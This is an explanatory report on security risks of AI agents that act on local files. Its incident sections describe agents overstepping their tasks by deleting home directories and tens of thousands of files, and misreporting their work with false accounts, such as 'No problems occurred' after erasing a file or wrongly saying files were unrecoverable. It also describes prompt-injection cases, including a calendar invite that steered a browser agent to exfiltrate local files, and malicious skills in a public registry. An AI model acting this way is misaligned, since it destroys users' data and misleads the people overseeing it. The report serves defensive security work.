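# Security risks of AI automations that read local documents and take actions on a user's behalf

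## How these automations work and why they can be misled

An AI automation, also called an agent, is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and carries it out with tools on a user's behalf. An agent that works on local documents reads a person's files and can also edit and delete files, run programs and send messages. The combination of reading and acting creates the security problem. If a chatbot misreads a contract, the user gets a wrong answer. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) observe in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the same sort of error becomes a concrete failure once a model can modify files or run code. Outsiders also write many of the documents an agent reads, and what they write can affect what it does next.

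*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Engineers usually call this software the harness. It is ordinary code that carries out the model's requests and applies any permissions the user has set.

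The products come in a few main kinds. Desktop assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and the open-source OpenClaw, manage files and work across several applications. Coding agents, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, write, run and debug software in a project folder. Agentic browsers click and fill in forms on websites for the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant category among agents that run on the user's own machine, so anyone judging an office assistant will often have to extrapolate from programmers' experience with coding agents.

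### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical law office, an AI assistant can read one matter folder (the papers of a single client's case), summarise it and email documents. A lawyer asks it to summarise the folder and draft an email telling the client where the case stands.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt in OpenAI's Codex, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its details, for example "list the files in this folder". The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*), so the harness lists the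 folder, adds the file names to the prompt as text, and sends the longer prompt back to the model, which again returns an answer or a tool call.

Suppose the folder holds the lawyer's notes, a contract, two letters from the other side's solicitor and a court notice. The model requests them one after another, and the text of each is added to the prompt. In the second letter, the solicitor mentions a new hearing date, so the model requests the court notice again to compare the dates, a step nobody planned. Its next tool call saves a draft email. It then writes the lawyer a message that contains no tool call, which ends the loop.

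This errand takes fewer than ten tool calls, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. The prompt grows with each call, and it still includes the earlier conversation when the user sends another message. A sentence from a letter that the assistant opened at the start can therefore influence an email it writes much later. If the harness condenses a long conversation to save space, that influence may end, or the condensed version may carry it forward.

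The assistant reaches the office's email account through a connector, which gives an automation access to another application or online account. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. The harness may not control everything a connector's tools do. Codex has a sandbox that limits which files and networks a process can reach, but Bolin explains that it covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Some tools run elsewhere. When a model calls Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers do the searching, and the application usually receives the result afterwards.

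Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, which covers where the agent runs and what data it can reach there. A law office cannot retrain the model, but it usually has some control over the other three. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

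### Fixed scripts and steps chosen at run time

The office could have automated part of this job with a macro, a short script whose author writes down every step in advance: open each file, copy the first page into a template, and save the result as a draft. An odd letter might crash the macro or make the draft useless, but it can't add a step to the macro unless the macro has a programming flaw.

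An agent has no such list. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's reply to NIST, describes agents as building their workflows as they run, choosing tools and chaining actions based on intermediate results. This is why the assistant could notice the conflicting dates. The paper adds that engineers find it harder to work out which states such a system can reach or to list the ways it might misbehave. This makes ordinary testing less reliable. If the macro works on ten folders, it will probably work on an eleventh with the same layout. Ten good runs of the agent are weaker evidence, because the eleventh folder may contain a sentence that leads to a sequence of actions none of the tests produced.

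Arunkumar and colleagues put the dependence in mathematical form. At each step *t* the agent receives an observation, such as the text of a file, and merges it into its memory *M*. From memory and observation the model generates a plan *Z*, and it then draws an action *A* from a probability distribution:

$$A_t \sim \pi(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

An agent's actions depend on its plan and memory, which both depend on what it has read. Someone who can write part of what the agent reads can therefore change the probability of every later action, including actions unrelated to that text. Because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, two runs on the same folder may also differ.

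Real products often fall between a macro and a free-running agent. Arunkumar and colleagues report that practice is shifting towards designs in which developers fix the permitted transitions and approval points and leave only local decisions to the model. A letter can do much less to redirect an assistant that always lists, reads, summarises and drafts, in that order, than one that may call any tool at any time.

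### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Older software has a long history of attacks in which data ends up running as instructions. The standard example is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The programmer passes the text from the form to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets that text as an instruction.

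In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model receives its whole prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in that process treats a lawyer's request as a command and a solicitor's letter in the same prompt as only material to read. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

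Developers try to add a boundary by labeling each part of the prompt with a role and training models to give the labels weight. In Codex, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of priority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

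Researchers measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes one such test, built on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the added instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. A high score means that the model usually keeps the two apart, which is useful but much weaker than the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

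Better labels would not settle every case either, because users sometimes want an agent to act on what a document contains. If the client writes to ask the office to use a new email address, the lawyer may want the assistant to make the change. But a forged letter could contain the same sentence. Whether the assistant should act depends on who wrote the letter and what the lawyer would want, and it may not be able to determine these from the text alone.

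### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that gets it to follow someone else's instructions instead of the user's. The term dates from 2022 and first referred to a slightly different attack, now called direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the application developer's instructions.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a document. Earlier work had assumed that the user does the prompting. In an indirect attack, the attacker needs no access to the application itself, and the user triggers the attack by making an ordinary request. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted retrieved text with executing arbitrary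 code, since the text can affect which tools the application calls and how. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling recruitment software to approve the candidate. The model, which should only have scored the CV, complies.

Direct injection matters little to the law office, because the lawyer already has the right to open the folder and send the email, and gains nothing by tricking the assistant into doing so. Indirect injection is a greater concern because a matter folder consists largely of untrusted content, meaning anything that an outsider could have written or changed, even if it is stored on the office's own disk. This includes the solicitor's letters, attachments that the client forwarded from someone else, and any paragraphs in the lawyer's own notes that were pasted from an email.

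### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write. The company lost its billing information.

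Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. He preferred to fix this with capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. Customers would have had no token for the billing file, so they could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

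The law office's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The opposing solicitor cannot open the matter folder or send mail from the office's account, but the assistant can do both. If a passage in the solicitor's letter leads the model to produce a tool call that emails a confidential memo, the harness receives a well-formed request from an authorised program and the mail server receives a valid login. Neither can detect that the letter prompted the request.

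Unlike the compiler, which engineers could fix, a language model is what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy", because the confusion lies in how the model processes text. David C recommends designing the system as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. For the office, this means asking whether the firm could live with the result if the opposing solicitor controlled the assistant, including its folder and email account.

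### Attack surface and error surface

Li and colleagues define attack surfaces as the inputs and channels that adversaries can control and might exploit. Documents and incoming emails are the obvious ones for the law office. The possible adversaries they list also include suppliers of tools and other components, people on the network path and anyone with access to the lawyer's computer.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Li and colleagues discuss this under "system failures", and the error surface is the set of ways an automation can go wrong without being attacked. The assistant might attach an internal draft instead of the final letter, or save its summary over a signed document. The model need not be at fault. Li and colleagues mention recovery mechanisms that repeat an action after an interruption, which in a law office could send a client the same email twice. NIST similarly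 distinguishes attacks that use adversarial data from the risk that an uncompromised model's own behaviour threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

An injected instruction and a model's own mistake can cause the same damage, such as sending a confidential memo to the wrong inbox. But evidence about one risk is poor evidence about the other. A model that resists every injected instruction in a test may still misaddress emails, and it may still run the wrong delete command in a folder that contains no text from outsiders.

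Zhong and colleagues point out that local agents run with the privileges of the user who starts them, so an agent can open or delete whatever the user can unless it is further restricted. Li and colleagues list the assumptions behind giving people such broad rights on desktop operating systems: most users act in good faith, the prospect of being caught deters many of the rest, and people work slowly. None of these assumptions holds well for an agent. It can go through a whole folder before anyone notices, and the user's good faith doesn't help if the agent is following instructions in text written by a stranger.

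An automation that can read more places, such as a downloads folder or an inbox, is more likely to encounter text from an outsider, and every additional tool increases what that text could make it do. Wider access also means that a simple mistake can affect more files. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned in joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK that over-privileged agents can amplify a single compromise, according to the trade site TechInformed. In the law office, the lawyer's login may open every client's matter, while the task needs only one folder and permission to save a draft. If the assistant inherits the login, all the other clients' papers are needlessly exposed to both risks.

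## Listing what the automation can read and do

Before the law office can limit its assistant's access to one folder and a draft, someone has to list what the assistant can reach now. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its effective blast radius. The reachable surface covers everything the agent could open, do or send data to. The blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. An access inventory records the reachable surface and is necessary for estimating the blast radius.

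### Drawing up the inventory

The inventory should start with what the software can open, which is usually more than the task requires. Most of a desktop assistant's access falls into seven categories.

| Kind of access | What to write down | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Folders | Each folder it can open, and whether it can edit or delete there | Subfolders and shared drives |
| Applications | Each program it can operate, through a connector or on screen | A file manager opens the whole disk |
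| Accounts | Each mailbox, calendar and online drive, with the permitted actions | One login may open every client's matter |
| Stored passwords | Saved logins, browser sessions, password managers | Sites where the user is already signed in |
| Network | Sites and services it can contact | Network limits that cover only some tools |
| Add-ons | Each skill, plugin and connector, with its publisher | Programs that come bundled with a plugin |
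| Scheduled runs | What runs, when, and with which of the above | Old tasks that nobody uses any more |

The entries should come from settings pages and account permissions rather than from asking the assistant, which can be wrong about its own permissions.

Each entry then gets two marks, the first of which is "read" or "write". The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* defines read tools as those that let the model see content, such as an inbox or a screenshot. Write tools perform actions, such as deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. Anthropic considers write tools inherently riskier, but OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone, so a "read" mark on a confidential folder still matters.

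The second mark shows whether a source is trusted or open to outsiders. Anthropic uses the term "trust boundary" for the set of sources that a user considers safe and under their control, such as personal files and company communications. Those examples are too broad for a law office, whose own files include the opposing solicitor's letters. Classifying items by who can write them is safer than classifying them by where they are stored. By that test, the matter folder and the inbox are open to outsiders, and so is the calendar, since strangers can send invitations. A folder of templates that only the firm's lawyers edit can count as trusted.

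The list also goes out of date. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could initially only read and search. On July 7, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, it gained tools to send email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings and update stored files, though administrators must consent and switch them on. In November Anthropic began letting individual subscribers in the US link their bank accounts. OpenAI recommends blocking newly added actions until the responsible person has reviewed them, so every entry needs a date and the name of the person responsible for it. Dartmouth's guidance for its own users, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, adds that they should consult the owner of the data where appropriate. In a law firm that would be the partner in charge of the matter.

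### How the entries combine in Cowork

According to Anthropic, an injection can succeed only if the model can both read information from outside the trust boundary and take actions that could compromise the user. If either condition is missing, Anthropic expects attacks to become "more difficult", but doesn't say they will fail. The two marks in the inventory correspond roughly to these conditions. One entry open to outsiders and one harmful write action are enough to meet both, even if they belong to unrelated applications, because everything the model reads ends up in the same prompt.

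An inventory can also be wrong about where the work happens, as Cowork shows. When Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026, it ran on the user's own computer. On October 6, Anthropic moved new tasks on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) to its own servers and removed the setting that kept them local. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that users can't switch back, though tasks they had already started stay on their computers. Their folders stay there too, but when a cloud task needs a local file, Claude fetches a copy through the desktop app, which is kept until the user deletes the session. A lawyer on one of these plans should therefore record that client documents go to Anthropic's servers, and check whether the firm's duties to its clients allow this. Anthropic refers users who want new tasks to run only on their computer to Claude Code.

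According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, closing the desktop app cuts a cloud session off from local folders, local add-ons, the browser and the screen. The session keeps running, and online connectors, such as one to a mailbox, don't depend on the app, so a lawyer who closes the laptop may not have stopped the assistant from sending email.

Each cloud session runs in a temporary, isolated environment that cannot reach the office network. This protects the lawyer's computer from faulty or hostile code that the model runs. But Anthropic warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". Like the mail server in the confused-deputy example, the isolated environment would let an email through because the lawyer granted the access used to send it. Cowork's network restrictions also don't apply to its web search and web fetch tools or to MCP connectors,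 so the network row of the inventory needs a separate line for each.

Computer use, in which the model clicks and types on the user's screen, can make the folder row badly wrong. Even if the lawyer connects only one matter folder, the model can open, change or delete files elsewhere through any application the lawyer approves. Cowork usually asks for permission before permanently deleting files, but not when the model deletes them this way. The model also takes screenshots, so it reads whatever is visible. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* strongly advises against using the feature to handle legal documents or contracts, and the law office should leave it off. Other users should list everything that each approved application can open. Before the user approves an application, Claude Code flags whether it gives access to the file system, the command line or system settings.

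The inventory should also include stored logins. Cowork's built-in browser is separate from the user's own, but users can import cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page. Each site that the imported cookies keep signed in counts as another account, usually with write access.

Add-ons can have the broadest access. A Cowork plugin may bundle skills (written instructions for a kind of task), connectors and further agents. Any local MCP server that comes with it runs on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program there. A cautious list records such an add-on as "reads and writes everything the user can", however narrow its description. Scheduled runs combine the abilities listed in the other rows and happen while nobody is watching. Anthropic advises against scheduling tasks that open sensitive files or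 send messages.

### Local files behind a calendar invitation

Comet, an agentic browser from Perplexity, could open files on the user's computer, as ordinary browsers can. A user listing what Comet could access would probably have included websites, email and a calendar but left out these files. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a demonstration in which researchers sent a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read files on the computer and sent their contents to an outside website.

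Zenity Labs reported the problem to Perplexity on October 22, 2025. Perplexity released a fix on January 23, 2026, but Zenity Labs found within days that it was incomplete. Perplexity released a second fix on February 11, and Zenity Labs confirmed on February 13 that it worked. By March 4 the press had covered the disclosure, including in Jungco's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (2026). Jungco adds that the researchers could also steer the agent into using password-manager extensions. Because the user was already signed in, the agent could potentially reach stored credentials without exploiting any flaw in the password manager.

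Perplexity changed Comet's code so that the agent can no longer open local files, whatever it has read, though the user still can. The second fix came sixteen weeks after the report. During those weeks, only users who already knew that the agent could open local files had a specific reason to keep it away from invitations.

### Malicious add-ons in a public registry

Users of OpenClaw download skills from a public registry called ClawHub. *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit by the security company Koi of all 2,857 skills then available. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as useful tools, including 17 that claimed to work with Gmail and other Google office services. Their instructions typically told the user to install another program first. On Macs, this program stole passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from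 the Desktop and Documents folders. By February 16, 2026, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a higher count from another security team, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by February 5. An attacker could publish a skill with a single text file and an account more than a week old.

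ClawHub may have had an unusually high share of malicious skills at the time. *SKILLLITE* (2026) mentions a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious. That is fewer than two in a thousand, compared with about one in eight in Koi's first audit. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the survey counted only skills whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious.

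Registries have since added automated checks, but these miss some malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's new screening had failed to block between February and May 2026. OpenClaw deleted them after the report. *MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that advertise security checks, including ClawHub.

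*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 65,175 ClawHub skills from June. About 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little sign that other users had looked at them. Among the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% mentioned at least one privileged capability, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful skills need such access, so it isn't evidence of malice, but a bad skill that has it could do a lot of damage. The registry's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. Xiong and Zhang also compared the scanners with human reviewers on a sample from a pool of 276 skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%.

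A clean scan is a weak reason to mark an add-on as trusted. The law office's assistant can summarise a folder without a downloaded skill, so the office can leave the add-on row of its inventory empty.

### Two rules for dangerous combinations

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, published a short test called *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. It asks whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to collect private data and send it out. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, and warns that they can easily create it by accident when they mix tools from different sources. Even a single connector may provide all three. For example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub could read public posts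 written by anyone, open private projects and publish what it found there.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
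- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes editing a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or through another reliable check. In Meta's main example, an email assistant, the developer can let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, keep real private data away from it, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

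Some designs pass Willison's test but not Meta's rule. Suppose the law office's assistant can edit and delete files in the matter folder but cannot send anything. It passes Willison's test, which concerns data theft. But it has all three of Meta's properties, because deleting a file changes state, and a passage in the solicitor's letter could lead it to delete the lawyer's notes. Meta's rule is better for an agent that works on files. Its remedy is more permissive, though, because it allows all three properties under supervision, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

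Within days, Willison pointed out a gap in Meta's version in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's version treats the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a firm's website could publish something defamatory.

Both rules also miss accidental deletion. If the folder held only the firm's own documents, the assistant would lack property A and would pass both tests, even with full permission to delete files. It could still delete the only copy of a signed contract by mistake. Meta says its rule does not sufficiently protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. Anyone using either rule should therefore review the write entries again, this time for harm the agent could do without an attacker. For each entry, the review should record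 what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent could finish before someone else has to decide.

### Three versions of the law-office assistant

The table below compares three versions of the assistant. All have read-only access to the matter folder, and none has web access or any way to send data out except the one shown.

| Version | Text from outsiders | Private data | Sends out | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Worst likely result |
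|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder only | Letters and forwarded attachments | One matter | No | 2 of 3 | A and B | A misleading summary |
| Folder plus incoming email | The same, plus anything a stranger emails | One matter and the inbox | No | 2 of 3 | A and B | A misleading summary that mixes in other clients' affairs |
| Folder plus sending | Letters and forwarded attachments | One matter | Yes | 3 of 3 | A, B and C | A confidential memo in the wrong inbox |

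Adding incoming email doesn't change the score, because both rules count the kinds of access, not the amount. It still increases exposure, because someone at the office normally has to save a letter to the folder, while a stranger can reach the assistant by email at any time.

Suppose the office has given the assistant the folder, the inbox and the power to send email. Disconnecting the inbox still leaves all three dangerous properties, because the solicitor's letters are in the folder. Disconnecting the folder makes the job impossible and leaves the assistant with a private inbox full of strangers' text. Removing the power to send helps most, because it breaks both combinations and adds little work. The assistant can still write the email, and the lawyer only has to check it, attach the documents and send it. This also gives the lawyer a chance to catch an ordinary slip, such as the wrong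 attachment.

Removing an automation's ability to send data out means blocking every channel it could use. Willison notes that a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks can all carry data to an attacker. OpenAI similarly notes that when an assistant drafts replies to customers, approving the final message does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, administrators can control individual tools within a connector, so they may be able to allow drafting and block sending. Elsewhere, the simplest option is to leave the mailbox unconnected and paste the draft into an email by hand.

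An assistant that cannot send anything can still change or delete files if it has write access. If it must save its summary, the office should give it a separate folder for that and keep its access to the matter folder read-only. If the product cannot enforce read-only access, the lawyer can connect a folder of copies instead.

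## Preventing and undoing mistakes made without an attacker

An automation that can write to a folder can ruin the files in it even without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of how this happens, presented at the operating systems conference SOSP 2026. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so.

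### What the public reports contain

Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where users post problems for a program's developers to fix. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

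The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents (confirmed harm), 49 as exploits (a demonstrated attack) and 83 as weaknesses (a flaw with no demonstrated harm). The impact figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

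| Aspect | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or otherwise changed files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm fell | Outside the project folder 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How the agent reacted | Carried on as if nothing was wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When the user noticed | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
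| Recovery | Easy 31%, with substantial effort 29%, partial loss 17%, total loss 23% |

Overwriting can be harder to spot than deletion because the file is still in the folder under its usual name. In some reported cases, the agent emptied the file or replaced real content with invented data. The agent's closing message is a poor check; for example, one agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

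The share of users who noticed immediately is probably too high, since people who never discover a damaged file can't report it. The 8% who stayed unaware are in the data only because security researchers reported their cases, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys.

### Why the losses happened

Zhong and colleagues examined how the harness, the model and the user contributed to the losses in all 290 reports. The harness contributed to 218, because its safeguards failed or its fixed rules did not suit the task. The model contributed to 168. The user contributed to 105 by approving actions automatically or with too little information to judge them. The counts overlap because one loss can involve several failures. For example, the model may issue a bad command that the harness fails to block after the user has switched off the approval prompts.

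The model's errors fall into three overlapping groups. The model took a wrong action in 130 reports, failed to follow the user's instructions in 56, and followed an attacker's instructions in 21.

| Model error | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deletes files when the user asked it to archive them |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes all the project's code when the user asked it to delete only files it had created |
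| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Mishandles a special character in a file name and deletes the user's home directory |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | Acknowledges a rule, then skips the step of checking it |
| Lost instruction | 28 | Continues without a rule that dropped out when the harness condensed a long session |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Follows instructions planted in a project file or web page |

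Prompt injection contributed to one in eight of the reports that involved a model error. The true proportion could be higher, because victims of a successful attack may never find out about it.

Given the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, telling the agent to be careful may not be enough to protect files. A lawyer could write "never delete anything in this folder" at the start of a session, and the model might still fail to follow it. If the harness drops that sentence when it condenses the conversation, even a model that follows every instruction it receives could not follow this one. The office should therefore enforce the rule with read-only access and treat the written instruction as an extra safeguard.

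Public reports cannot show how often such harm happens per task. Coding agents have millions of users, and the study has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A law office therefore can't use it to estimate how many of its next thousand summaries will damage a file. The study doesn't rank products either, since Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect how many users it has and where they tend to post complaints. Dramatic losses probably attract more reports than small ones, and the people reporting are mostly programmers. The study is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur and how often people who report one can't get everything back.

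### Three losses from August to November 2026

Reports have continued since the study's data ended, some about much newer models. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who uses many AI agents, found that they left junk in his computer's temporary folder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and clear it out afterwards without deleting files still in use. Guillemot rejected the first version as too complicated. The agent then started a second copy of itself to look for dangers in the script, and Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched models, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

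According to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse to delete the temporary folder and Guillemot's home directory, which held his own files. The script passed. The model then cleaned up after the test using a variable (a named value in a program) that still contained the location of the home directory, so it deleted that directory. Guillemot stopped the process, but he had already lost 700 GB of data and a week's work.

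Campbell (2026) reproduced Guillemot's post of August 26, which gives a simpler explanation. Claude tested its protection on the home directory, and the protection didn't work. Guillemot wrote "It's all gone" and didn't mention any recovery. Both versions depend on his account and the screen output he posted. Tom's Hardware suggests the change of model may have contributed, but this is hard to establish from a single run.

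In September, another developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds (InternetUA, *«Я щось зламав»*, 2026). The developer was repairing software that analysed historical data on stock options, and had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but leads to a folder somewhere else, and these led to the live files.

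While clearing out an old test copy, Claude Code mistook junctions, which are links to other folders, for ordinary folders and deleted the files they led to. It removed about 55,550 files instead of the roughly 7,300 the job required. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written the clean-up script itself.

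The developer used Git, a program that records successive versions of files, but Claude Code had deleted the stored versions too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable and that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The story is based on the developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports the loss as an allegation.

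The third case, from November, is closest to the law office's situation. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) quotes the message he found when he returned. Claude had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and a set of notes from 2023, and it wrote that they were impossible to restore. It also mentioned one wrong citation but had not edited the lecture notes.

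Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude's response attributed the deletion to carelessness, which doesn't explain how a page-numbering task led to deleted files. The account comes from a post Baude shared as a public warning.

Users of other companies' products describe similar losses, though each account here comes only from the user who posted it. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that Codex deleted about 240 GB after the user asked it to move some source code to another drive. The user had earlier redirected several standard Windows folders to that drive. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's forum, reports that a user of the coding agent Antigravity lost a whole system drive, including decades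 of personal files that had no online copy.

In the two developers' cases, the agent did the damage while cleaning up, after earlier work had succeeded. Nothing Baude had asked for should have required deletion. The law office therefore can't tell which jobs need protection by looking for the word "delete" in the request. If the assistant has write access, "renumber the exhibits" needs the same protection as "remove the duplicates".

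### Backups out of the automation's reach

An agent that runs with the user's permissions can usually delete any backup the user can delete. This includes copies in a neighboring folder, on a drive that stays plugged in, or in an online account the agent can reach through a connector. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a version history, but the same clean-up script could reach it.

An agent asked to make a backup can delete the files it was supposed to protect. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

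Synchronisation also offers less protection than it seems to, because a service that keeps a folder identical on two computers will normally copy deletions too. Baude got his files back because Dropbox could also restore deleted files. Such services often keep deleted files only for a limited time, so a loss that nobody notices for months may be permanent. An agent with full access to the online account might also be able to permanently erase the deleted files.

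The law office would be safer with a separate backup program that saves to an account whose password is not on the lawyer's computer. The program should keep old versions for several months, because a backup that holds only the latest version will soon replace a good contract with a damaged one. If the backup runs nightly, a mistake at five in the afternoon can destroy a day's work, so the lawyer should run an extra backup before giving the assistant a large job. Someone should also check that the backup works by occasionally restoring a few documents and opening them.

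The backup should cover everything the assistant can change, which may be much more than the folder it is supposed to work in. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. The access inventory lists the places to cover.

If something goes wrong, the lawyer should stop the agent before trying to repair the damage. One agent in the study corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, losing every connector configuration and access token in it. Another made up recovery steps. The lawyer should also disregard an agent's statement that files are permanently lost until someone has checked the backup, since Claude told Baude this about files he later recovered.

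### Version control and its gaps

A backup restores files from last night or last week. Version control can restore a file from an hour ago and show which lines have changed since. In Git, this works for any version the user saved by making a "commit". Zhong and colleagues mention Git as an example of how users recovered in the 31% of reports where recovery was easy.

They also identify several gaps in Git's protection. Git tracks only selected files inside one project folder, so it can't restore anything elsewhere on the computer, and users often set it to ignore large or sensitive files. It also can't restore work the user hasn't yet saved in Git, which caused some of the partial losses in the study. Finally, it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Copying the history to a remote server that the agent can't change fixes this last problem but not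 the others.

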